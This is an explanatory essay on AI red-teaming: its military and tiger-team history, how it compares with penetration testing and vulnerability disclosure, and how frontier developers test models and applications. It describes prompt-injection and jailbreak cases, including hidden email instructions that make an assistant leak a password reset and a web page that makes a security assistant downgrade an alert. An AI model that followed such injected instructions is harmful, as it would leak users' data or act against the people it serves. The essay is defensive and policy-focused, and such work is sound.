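# Red-teaming of AI applications: how frontier developers do it, and whether regions can build public testing on it

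## What red-teaming is and how it reached AI

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before anyone else does. The system can be a war plan, a bank's computer network or a chatbot. In artificial intelligence, it usually means that people, and increasingly programs, try to make a model misbehave, for example by getting it to explain how to build a weapon or leak private data it can reach. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) do this before they release a new model. Some governments now do it as well.

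Red-teamers look for ways a system can fail and choose for themselves how to search. In benchmarking, by contrast, every model answers the same fixed list of questions under the same scoring rule. This makes models easy to compare, but it only catches failures that the benchmark's designers thought of. When testers tried the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, they found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, which few people would have thought to test for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and describes how the company combines the two methods. Human testers explore areas that don't yet have a reliable benchmark, and OpenAI can then turn their findings into automated tests for later models.

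An audit checks whether a product or an organisation meets a written standard, often through documents and interviews, and may not involve any attack. A penetration test is much closer to red-teaming. It is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a defined computer system and report the weaknesses found. Security professionals generally use "red team" for something broader, in which the attackers imitate a real adversary, pursue a goal such as reaching a particular database, and find out whether the defenders notice. AI red-teaming often involves no break-in. For example, a tester might persuade a chatbot to produce hate speech through ordinary conversation.

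### War games and tiger teams

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game. The Prussian army adopted it in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). American planners kept the colours for their Cold War simulations, where red normally stood for the Soviet Union. In the first of the Sigma games of 1964, which officials played while President Johnson was deciding how deeply to involve the United States in Vietnam, red stood for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a separate yellow team represented communist China, according to a Hoover Institution account.

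Some of this work became permanent, including a US Navy programme that began in the early 1970s and looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American ballistic-missile submarines. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, attributed the programme's long life to stable money, access to the details of the submarines, freedom to criticise, and a line to a senior official outside the submarine programme who had the power to fix problems. Most red teams the board reviewed had more difficulty, and it called the Pentagon's overall record "mixed at best".

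Computers became a target when time-sharing spread in the 1960s and let users at separate terminals work on one machine at the same time, with their programs and data side by side in its memory. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the US military's distinct concern with computer security from this change, because the armed services wanted people with different security clearances to share machines. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that such a system must treat its users' programs as hostile. The Air Force tested whether a machine could withstand hostile users by having groups of specialists, called tiger teams, attack it.

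Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who served on these teams, describes their work in *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979). The team would log in as an ordinary user with access to a small part of the system and try to reach the rest. Every time, it found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one IBM machine that held confidential procurement information, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. The team also got into Multics, an operating system with the best security design Schell had met, and planted a hidden entrance of fewer than ten instructions among about 100,000 in the manufacturer's master copy. The manufacturer could not find it, even knowing that it existed and how it worked, and distributed it to every Multics site. Later the manufacturer corrected all the flaws the team had reported, but the team got in again through a flaw that the corrections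 had introduced.

The expert panel that the Air Force commissioned questioned the value of tiger teams as a test, even though no known team had failed by then (Anderson, 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*). The panel argued that the result depends heavily on who is on the team, and that repairing the flaws a team finds gives no assurance that it found them all. If a team fails to get in, one can conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". The panel wanted designers to build security in from the start, in a small core of software that could be shown to be correct.

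This argument applies more strongly to AI models, because the panel's preferred remedy is not available for them. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and prove what it will refuse to do. Developers attack their models because they have no better method, and they learn as little from a failed attack as the Air Force did.

By the 1980s the National Security Agency had its own red teams assessing classified systems, and the practice spread through government and then business. Majumdar and colleagues describe how its scope widened after the attacks of September 2001, as red teams sent deceptive emails to employees, tested the locks on buildings, and checked whether anyone responded. Large technology companies began to keep their own red teams, so the method was available when those companies started to release AI.

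### The move into AI

In 2018, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a report on the malicious use of artificial intelligence that proposed, among other measures, red-teaming AI. They mainly had in mind AI-assisted hacking and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model err. They thought systematic stress-testing of AI systems in real use had only just begun, and they left several questions open, including who should be responsible for red-teaming and what would motivate them to do it.

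Microsoft's AI Red Team almost certainly dates from the same year, 2018. According to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a company feature from July 2024, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team that year. Siva Kumar gives the same date in a column for SC Media, and Microsoft repeated it in January 2025. A near-identical version of the feature on the site of ABES, a Brazilian software industry association, gives 2019.

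Microsoft's red team began in the traditional way, with cybersecurity experts probing for security weaknesses. Meanwhile, another group at the company, under Forough Poursabzi, was studying whether generative AI (models that produce text or images) could harm people even when nobody had hacked it. The two groups merged, and the combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. From then on, "red-teaming" at Microsoft covered both stolen data and offensive answers, and much of the industry came to use the word the same way.

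Other developers were slower. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that organisations building AI run red-team exercises and share their methods, and found the existing approaches inadequate for AI. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), AI red teams still existed mostly inside large industry and government laboratories. OpenAI began to bring in outside testers in 2022 for DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. The testers found that requests worded in a certain way could get sexually explicit pictures past the system's defences, which OpenAI strengthened before deployment. Ahmad and colleagues report that the company has used external red-teamers for its frontier releases ever since.

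Red-teaming became widely known in AI only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in the field knew the term at the time unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. By August 2023 the White House was co-hosting a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined the term for the US government as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition added that this testing is often done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and most often by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The flaws it listed ranged from discriminatory outputs to the risk of misuse. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write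 guidelines for such testing.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but its definition of AI red-teaming remained in use. Majumdar and colleagues used almost the same sentence later that year as their working definition, although they disapprove of much of what people do under that name.

### Testing a model, testing an application

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI application is the product a company builds around a model, including standing instructions, data sources, tools the model can use, and filters on inputs and outputs. ChatGPT and a bank's customer-service assistant are both applications, and both could use the same model.

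When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, it red-teamed both the chatbot and the model underneath it. Its responsible-AI experts tested the model, OpenAI's GPT-4, before the company developed the product. Later, a team of dozens spent hundreds of hours testing the chatbot and the whole search experience. Microsoft wrote in an August 2023 blog post that red-teaming a model shows early on how people could misuse it and where its limits lie. It said that red-teaming the application finds failures beyond the model's own safety training and shows whether the product's additional protections work.

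Those protections are called safeguards, a term that covers any measure intended to stop harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting which tools it can use. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences, such as an elaborate pretext for a request the model would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works for a single request.

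In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that an application will read, and the application follows them against the user's interest. For example, a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the contents of the inbox. The assistant that sorts the user's email follows the instruction because it can't distinguish what the user wants from the text it reads. This can happen without any mistake by the user, who may never find out.

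Testing the bare model would not have exposed that leak, because a bare model has no inbox. Conversely, a jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product's filters. A result at one level is therefore weak evidence about the other. Results at either level can also go out of date. At the application level, developers can change the standing instructions overnight.

### One word, several activities

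By 2023, "red-teaming" covered a wide enough range of work to trouble policymakers. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University objected that the term had come to mean typing prompts into a chatbot until it said something bad. That meaning leaves out AI systems that do not take written input, as well as model theft, data extraction through connected software, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. Prompting a chatbot this way is also closer to stress-testing than to imitating a real attack. CSET wanted a shared definition that restored the security content and also covered safety. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) goes further and treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming.

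Majumdar and colleagues think the narrowing of red-teaming started earlier, when cybersecurity turned it into a purely adversarial exercise. They see it as a way of challenging a plan, which should begin before anything exists to attack, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. Microsoft accepts a broad meaning. Its 2023 post calls AI red-teaming an "umbrella term", and the company's targets include harmful answers that an ordinary user might get by accident.

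The term "red team" has no strict original meaning. The Defense Science Board observed in 2003 that people already disagreed about what constitutes one, and its own list included devil's advocates and advisory boards as well as mock enemies. A loose definition does little harm inside a company, where colleagues know what the red team does, but it matters a good deal in a legal requirement. CSET warned that a testing rule without an agreed definition would be "wide open for interpretation".

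If a law only required developers to red-team their models before release, very different tests would satisfy it. One company could run a collection of hostile prompts through the bare model over a weekend, while another could give outside specialists three months with the finished product, its tools and its data, and let them try to steal the model as well. Both could truthfully tell the regulator that they had red-teamed their models. The definition in the 2023 order would not have distinguished between them, because it qualified every demanding element with "often" or "most often".

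A better specification would help more than a better definition. The rule could specify which version testers must attack, which safeguards must be switched on, and how much time and access testers must have at minimum. It could also name the attacker to imitate, since a bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service call for different tests. It would also have to set out what happens when testers find nothing, because if the regulator counts a clean report as a pass, every developer has a reason to hire a weak team.

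## What AI red-teaming takes from penetration testing, and where the two differ

Penetration testers settle most of these points in writing before they touch a system. The standard American account of their method is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Repair and a retest should follow, and somebody has to warn any other organisations that use the same faulty product. AI red teams have copied some of these stages, changed others and left several out.

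### Scope, rules and reconnaissance

Before any attack begins, the testers and the system's owner decide which machines the test covers and what it should find out, and a manager signs off on the plan. They also write rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints" for carrying out a security test. The rules may ban certain tools, restrict risky attacks to the night hours, or tell testers to stop before a step that would do damage. If testers come across a real intruder, Scarfone and colleagues advise them to report it at once and leave the affected machines alone. Testers also log each command with its time and the machine it came from. The log helps the owner tell the testers' activity from a criminal's, and it protects the testers if people blame them for something that breaks that week.

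The owner also has duties. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, the 2025 paper by Anusha Sinha, Keltin Grimes and colleagues, lists some of them: giving legal protection to testers who act in good faith, stating clearly who will warn other affected parties, and allowing publication after a grace period.

Much AI red-teaming starts without the written agreements used in penetration testing. A researcher who jailbreaks a public chatbot from home has agreed only to the developer's usage policy, and leading developers' policies often don't protect good-faith security research. In-house teams are better off. Google's, for example, works under written rules of engagement.

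The scope of a test also differs. A conventional scope lists machines, accounts and network addresses. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, want the scope for an AI application to list behaviour too. They imagine an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company's analysts, looks up background on the web and recommends which alerts to escalate. An attacker puts instructions on a web page that the assistant will consult, telling it to treat a certain alert as harmless. If the assistant follows them, the analysts miss a break-in, although the attacker has stolen no password and entered no server. A test whose scope covers only servers would miss this. The owner has to decide in advance that the assistant must never downgrade a serious alert without an analyst's approval, and then let testers plant pages, emails or tickets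 to see if it does.

After planning, penetration testers do reconnaissance. They collect network addresses, employees' names and software version numbers, and sometimes go through the rubbish for passwords. Then they run a scanning program that identifies which machines respond and what software they run, and compares the results with databases of known vulnerabilities. This gives the testers a list of possible weaknesses, many of them false alarms.

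AI red teams have mostly dropped both steps. The way into a chatbot is obvious, and no database lists a particular model's weaknesses as thoroughly as existing ones list those of a particular version of Windows. The nearest equivalent to a scanner is a program that replays old jailbreaks. It is useful, but a hit shows only that one input worked, whereas a scanner's hit usually identifies a component that somebody can update.

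Skipping reconnaissance is much harder to justify when testing an application. An assistant may read emails, web pages, support tickets and its own notes from earlier conversations, and strangers can write to several of these. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that testers first map all of these routes and record who could use each one. For example, anybody can send an email, but normally only an insider can edit the company's internal documents.

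### Attack, report, repair

During the attack phase, testers try to exploit each suspected weakness to find out if it is real. One weakness rarely gives them full access, so they may get into an ordinary user's account and search from there for another weakness that takes them further. Most penetration tests look for weaknesses that can be combined in this way.

Like penetration testers, AI red teams are persistent, rephrasing a request until something works. But many stop at the first bad answer, where a penetration tester would ask what it lets an attacker do next. Sinha and colleagues report a common criticism of academic jailbreak research, that researchers pursue small gains in success rate and ignore easier ways for an attacker to get the same material, such as a web search.

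AI red teams sometimes find flaws in the software around the model. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, examined an application that processes video with generative AI and found a server-side request forgery, a familiar software flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf.

A penetration test report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a repair. Scarfone and colleagues also ask for root causes. Ten unpatched machines may all result from one department installing updates late, and correcting that practice is more useful than patching the machines. For AI systems, Allahbakhsh and colleagues rule out findings such as "the model was fooled". They want the report to state what access the attacker had, what the application did, which of its purposes failed, how often this happened, and over how many trials. They also distinguish attacks that defeat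 the application's purpose, attacks that only influence its behaviour, and ordinary mistakes that no attacker caused.

Human judges still have to do much of this sorting. According to CSET, judges at one public red-teaming exercise worked through the weekend to check every report by hand.

AI red-teaming differs most from penetration testing in the retest. After a conventional repair, testers repeat the attack that worked before, and if it now fails, they have good evidence that that hole is closed, though they may still find a new one, as the Air Force's tiger team did with Multics. Repeating an old jailbreak gives much weaker evidence, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse that wording while a paraphrase still works. A useful retest therefore has to include new attacks of the same type, and somebody has to decide how many are enough. Majumdar and colleagues consider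 tracking, repair and verification essential, and call red-teaming without them "merely a performative exercise".

### Coordinated disclosure

A flaw in a widely used product affects people who had no part in the test. Security researchers therefore use coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix, and then one of them publishes the details so that customers know to install it. If several vendors share the flaw, a neutral coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, can contact them all.

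Each publicly known flaw gets a numbered entry in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score. Large vendors issue the numbers for their own products and often publish on a schedule. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) gives the examples of Microsoft, which publishes monthly, and Oracle, quarterly.

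National law can restrict how researchers share the flaws they find. Since September 2021, China has required vendors of network products to report vulnerabilities to a government ministry within two days. It also prohibits researchers from publishing details before a fix exists and from sharing them with any foreign organisation except the vendor. If the authorities apply these rules to AI products, a researcher in China who finds a flaw common to several models could report it to each developer but not to a foreign coordinator. Any region that wants to pool its test results would first have to check for such rules.

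AI developers have copied parts of vulnerability disclosure from security testing, mainly reporting forms and bounties, but their reporting systems are not well coordinated. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53 and classified flaws in different ways. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Google named four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme, and sent reports of content violations elsewhere. Experienced researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw, and organisations that received reports did not pass them on by default.

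That last gap has had consequences. Researchers found a way to make a model reproduce text from its training data. They told OpenAI, which patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, to close such gaps. A reporter fills in one form and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the system now feeds into the existing platform of the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can contact the affected vendors and issue CVE numbers. It is not yet clear how many AI flaws this will get repaired.

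### What the published work covers

A count of published papers also shows the gaps at each stage. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, and recorded which stages of an engagement each set of papers reported.

All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None reported pre-engagement work, in which testers and the owner agree on scope and rules, and none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

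The count of zero out of 99 reflects what gets published more than what testers do. An academic who attacks a model through its public interface has no client, and so has no rules of engagement to report. Commercial testers do have clients but probably publish very little. Microsoft's case also shows that at least one AI red team exploits ordinary software. Still, the count shows that someone who learned AI red-teaming from the research literature would learn almost nothing about half of a cyber engagement, and that the cyber literature would not show them an attack on a model.

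### Four differences

Some of these omissions come from carelessness or from the field being new, and AI red teams could correct them by borrowing more from penetration testing. Others come from differences between AI models and conventional software, which better habits won't remove.

A conventional exploit usually works every time under the same conditions. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request in full the next time. One alarming reply is therefore weak evidence. One refusal is even weaker, because an attacker who can try a thousand times will probably find a failure that occurs once in a hundred. Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask testers to report the number of trials, the share that succeeded, and the exact version and settings of the system. Penetration testers sometimes need repeated trials too. Scarfone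 and colleagues list race conditions among the common software flaws, and exploiting one may take many tries because the attack must catch a program at the right instant. But a programmer can find and remove a race condition, while randomness is part of how a model normally works.

Most software vulnerabilities can be fixed with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. For instance, researchers have known for more than a decade that slight changes to an image can make a classifier misidentify it, and they have made little progress in preventing this. Developers also can't recall copies of a model they have released for public download, so even a partial fix may never reach those copies.

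Sinha and colleagues answer that cybersecurity also has flaws that cannot be patched, and give two examples. The first is Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next and running those instructions early. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves traces that a hostile program can use to work out secrets. The second is the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. The protocol has no built-in way to check these announcements, so a false one can divert other people's traffic. In both cases the industry blocks the attacks it knows about, makes new ones harder and adds further layers of defence. AI developers now do much the same with jailbreaks.

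Defenders in the two fields behave similarly but differ in what they know. Engineers understand why Spectre works, and could get rid of it if customers would accept much slower processors. They also know how networks could check each other's announcements, but tens of thousands of independent networks would have to change. Nobody knows what change would make a language model refuse every dangerous request and still answer the harmless ones. Spectre and the routing protocol are also famous exceptions, whereas red-teaming a model normally finds weaknesses that nobody can fully repair.

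The difference matters much less for an application, since its builder can often block what an attacker wants to do. If an email assistant can't forward messages without the user's approval, a hidden instruction to forward the inbox does far less harm, even though the model is just as likely to follow it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend such limits, along with labels that mark outside text as untrusted. A cyber red team would recognise both as ordinary security engineering. So a test of an application should usually produce a list of repairs, while a test of a model may only produce an estimate of how hard it is to break.

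Penetration testing also assumes that a system's owner suffers when it fails. A company hires testers because it would lose money and customers in a theft, and it can rank their findings by how much each would hurt. The worst failures of an AI model may hurt people other than its developer. A user who asks for instructions for making a weapon and gets them has no reason to complain, and the developer may lose nothing unless the story comes out. Yet the developer usually chooses the testers, decides which harms to test for and judges which findings are serious. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting virologists, chemists or psychologists about harms outside a security team's knowledge, which improves the testing but leaves the developer in charge of it. Security regulators have faced a milder form of this problem with banks, whose collapse harms people besides their shareholders. This is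 part of the argument for the European rules that require large banks to undergo test attacks modelled on those of real criminals.

Finally, software vulnerability catalogues don't fit AI failures. A CVE entry normally names a product and the affected versions, so customers can check whether they need an update. A jailbreak may work to different degrees on models from four companies, then stop working on one when its developer makes an unannounced change. Some failures involve no attack, such as a model giving worse advice to people who write in dialect. Longpre and colleagues use the word "flaw" for anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers the dialect case, but policies differ, so one developer may permit what another counts as a flaw.

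Sinha and colleagues propose a way to keep the existing catalogues. Security professionals already have a second list, Common Weakness Enumeration, for types of weakness rather than individual cases. Prompt injection could go on that list, and a particular email assistant's vulnerability to it could get its own CVE entry. This would work well for applications, which have names, vendors and version numbers. It would help less with a hosted model that changes every few weeks, and hardly at all with harm that involves no attacker.

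### A branch of cybersecurity, or a field of its own

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should be a branch of cyber red-teaming, mainly because attackers take the easiest way in, whether it runs through a model or a badly configured server. A red team that tests only one of the two no longer imitates a real adversary. They add that secure components can combine into an insecure system, so separate teams could each approve their half and miss the failure. Cybersecurity also absorbed the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices without creating a new profession for each, and extending its institutions would be cheaper than building new ones.

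Others want AI to have its own arrangements, including separate disclosure centres and bug bounties with different rules. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI (2024)* argues for a separate process. Reporting of harm from AI is still ad hoc, and flaws in machine-learning models raise problems that software vulnerabilities do not. Some practitioners also see the work as wider than security. At an industry panel that the Cloud Security Alliance wrote up, Gavin Klondike said that AI red-teaming "incorporates safety, ethics, and system behavior, not just security". Another worry is that adopting cybersecurity's procedures too early could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

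Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems differ in kind from other software, their vulnerabilities do not. That is convincing where there is an attacker. The email assistant that leaks an inbox is a security failure, and there are already people who handle such failures. The argument is less convincing for a chatbot that encourages a distressed user's delusions, because there is no attacker and threat intelligence about criminal groups doesn't help. Several of these researchers also work at the Software Engineering Institute, which runs the CERT Coordination Center, so they are recommending that the field build on institutions like their own.

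The practical argument for building on those institutions is still strong. A new disclosure centre would have to find staff, earn vendors' trust and negotiate its own agreements, while CERT has done this for decades. FLARE-AI may be a workable compromise, because its form accepts every kind of flaw and sends each report to whoever can deal with it, including security bodies. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, who advised the project, wants AI researchers to enter the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed". The field would have to change a lot to handle harms that involve no attacker, and a separate body with medical or social expertise might serve the public better for those.

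Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming has become a search for flaws in models, which has pushed out the wider questioning it was supposed to involve. Their criticism applies to both camps. They would have red teams examine an AI system's whole life, in seven stages from the first idea to retirement, with model testing as one part of the work. At the beginning, the team would ask whom the system might hurt and what it must never do. During operation, it would ask whether anyone would notice the system slowly getting worse. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the stored data and to the people who had come to depend on the service.

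They blame cybersecurity for narrowing red-teaming to attack, yet they want AI teams to adopt its reporting, monitoring and disclosure, and they admit that its practices may not transfer to systems that behave unpredictably. They rely more on argument than on measurement. But the count of papers gives them some support, because none of the 99 AI papers reported the pre-engagement stage, when testers and owner would discuss what a system is for.

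If a red team's work extends as far as they propose, to the business case, the data, the model, the staff and the eventual shutdown, the team is doing most of what managers, lawyers and auditors already do, and it may have little time left to attack anything. A developer could also hold a few workshops about assumptions and call that red-teaming. It would be safer to keep the attack as a separate task with its own report, and to let the testers challenge the plan as well. For example, if a hospital hires a red team to attack its new symptom-checking chatbot, the rules of engagement should allow the team to report that patients would be safer with a nurse on the telephone.

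## How red teams inside the large developers work

Frontier developers have their own red teams and divide the work by the kind of failure they look for. Someone who can trick an email assistant into leaking an inbox usually can't judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and neither skill is much help in deciding whether a chatbot has answered a suicidal teenager well.

### Who does the testing

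Google has separate teams for testing security and testing for abusive content. For security, it has a traditional red team and a newer AI Red Team. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt's *How Google Does It* (2026), the AI Red Team imitates adversaries such as foreign governments, criminals, activists and disloyal employees. Its members know how models work, and they get help from the traditional team when an attack has to begin with an ordinary break-in, for instance to reach the systems that supply a model's training data. Google's Trust and Safety team tests for abusive content. The AI Red Team uses that team's findings, along with attack research from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and reports on real attackers from Google's threat intelligence analysts.

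Microsoft's AI Red Team tests for both security problems and harmful content. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Some of these were models on their own, and others were applications such as copilots, Microsoft's name for AI assistants built into other software. The team defines harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI and leaves standard safety benchmarks to partner teams. It leaves fixes to product teams, which have the resources to make them.

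Anthropic's Frontier Red Team concentrates on dangerous capabilities, meaning the serious harm that a model could help somebody do. A job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, describes it as a small team in the company's Policy organisation that works on cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. A second advertisement, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, adds slower-moving dangers, such as businesses that AI runs by itself. The person hired for that job would work closely with two other groups, Safeguards and Societal Impacts.

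The risks that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies have become more pressing. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic judged that its models were nearing or passing undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and had expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but did not yet add substantially to national security risks. By June 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups do harm with chemistry or biology.

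To test for more ordinary harmful content, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a difficult user, with a persona, aims and tactics. A Claude model then plays that user in a long conversation with the model under test, and the experts review the transcripts. They found, for example, that Mythos 5 detected when a user requested the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and refused the later parts, but that it sometimes gave too much technical detail early in a conversation, before the user's purpose was clear.

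Most published tests cover models that are nearly ready for release. OpenAI now tests earlier as well, because it considers some models dangerous even inside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own risk scale. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required Astra to pass a set of alignment tests before staff could use it. It restricted the model's use at first, then made it more widely available as a coding agent. Before the public release, OpenAI also ran internal and external jailbreak tests and fixed the problems they found.

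### Why the product matters more than the model

Fabian and Rosenblatt think the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a company has built the model into a product and given it the ability to act. A bare model holds little that an attacker wants apart from its weights, the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to copy it. Once the model can read business documents, order food or unlock a front door, anyone who can talk it into misbehaving gains some control over those things. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare this to social engineering, the security term for tricking people, because the attacker persuades the model instead of exploiting an error in code.

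They give no count to support "vast majority", but Microsoft's experience agrees with theirs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, testers used hostile prompts in a less common language to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used prompt injection to get a script that called those functions and returned private user data.

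The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A criminal can use a model that writes working exploits without attacking a product such as an email assistant, so Anthropic runs its cyber capability tests on the model with safeguards off. The large developers need both kinds of testing, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model mostly needs the kind Google describes.

### Planning an attack on an email assistant

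Suppose one of these companies is about to launch an assistant that can read a user's email and send messages. The testing steps in this hypothetical example mostly follow what the developers publish about their own tests.

The red team begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and why. Google's testers first decide who the attacker is and what that person could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible damage and working backwards, because this makes the findings more likely to matter outside the test. For the assistant, the worst outcomes might be leaking private mail to a stranger or sending an unwanted message in the user's name.

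The team then asks who could cause each of these. A scammer needs only an email account to send the assistant hidden instructions. A dishonest user might want it to write and send hundreds of fraudulent letters. That worry is realistic, because Microsoft's team jailbroke an advanced model, connected it to speech software, and got a system that could hold a persuasive scam conversation aloud.

Microsoft's threat models also include users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a model to give harmful content to an ordinary user by accident than to someone who deliberately extracts it. Most safety research, however, assumes an attacker. The email assistant's threat model should therefore include a user who is grieving, drunk, or fifteen years old.

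Next, the team and the product's managers agree on the scope. They choose the version the company intends to launch, with its filters on and a mailbox connected. They include image attachments, because Microsoft once tested a model that usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the words were in a picture. They also include the ordinary software around the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the pieces in which the service sent them. The flaw was not in the model, and only a safer way of transmitting its replies could fix it.

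The team can skip some tests. A small model may be unable to decode certain encodings, in which case testers don't need to try hiding instructions in them, but a larger model that can decode them needs the test. The team can probably leave tests of weapons knowledge to the specialists who test the underlying model, since access to a mailbox adds little to that danger.

Google's rules of engagement would suit this test with few changes. Its testers may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They never access real customer data, even when a flaw would let them. To test the assistant, they would create mailboxes for invented people and fill them with invented mail, including a bank statement and a password reset. They could not exploit a flaw in another company's mail server, although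 a real criminal might well do so.

Google's testers also log everything they do, for the same reasons that penetration testers do. They also review the log with the defenders afterwards, to compare it with what the defenders noticed. If the assistant sent the invented bank statement to a stranger and no alarm went off, the company learns that its monitoring failed as well as the assistant.

### Probing by specialists

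Human testers usually try simple attacks first. Academic researchers have developed methods that use a model's internal workings to calculate which input will make it fail, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well and sometimes better. The calculated attacks take a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give, so real attackers seldom use them.

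In the invented test, a security specialist sends one of the users an email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to forward the password reset to an outside address. The assistant ignores the instruction at first but follows it after a dozen rewordings. The tester then runs the successful version 50 times, and it works six times. Microsoft's team also ran each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias. It used prompts such as one about a secretary and a boss, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

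Other testers look for failures that a security specialist might not recognise. People who speak the users' languages check whether the assistant refuses harmful requests as reliably in those languages as in English. Microsoft found that its Phi-3.5 models refused surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although their safety training was only in English. The company doesn't know how well this holds for languages with much less text online. A fraud investigator can judge whether the scam letters an assistant agrees to write would fool anybody. Microsoft lets language models judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but relies on human experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

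Red teams also test for harm that involves no attack. Microsoft has tested chatbots by having testers pose as people who have lost someone or intend to harm themselves, and it is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. In a hypothetical test, a tester playing a user in despair asks the assistant to tidy up some goodbye letters to the family and send them in the morning. The assistant does exactly what the user asked, correcting the spelling and scheduling the letters.

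### The strain on testers

The person who found that failure had to pretend to be suicidal for hours and read the replies. Other red-teamers spend their days getting models to produce racist abuse or descriptions of violence, then reading the results closely enough to grade them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers may see disproportionate amounts of disturbing material. They want every team to have mental health support and procedures that let people stop when they need to. Microsoft uses research on wellbeing to shape its own practice and contributes to that research.

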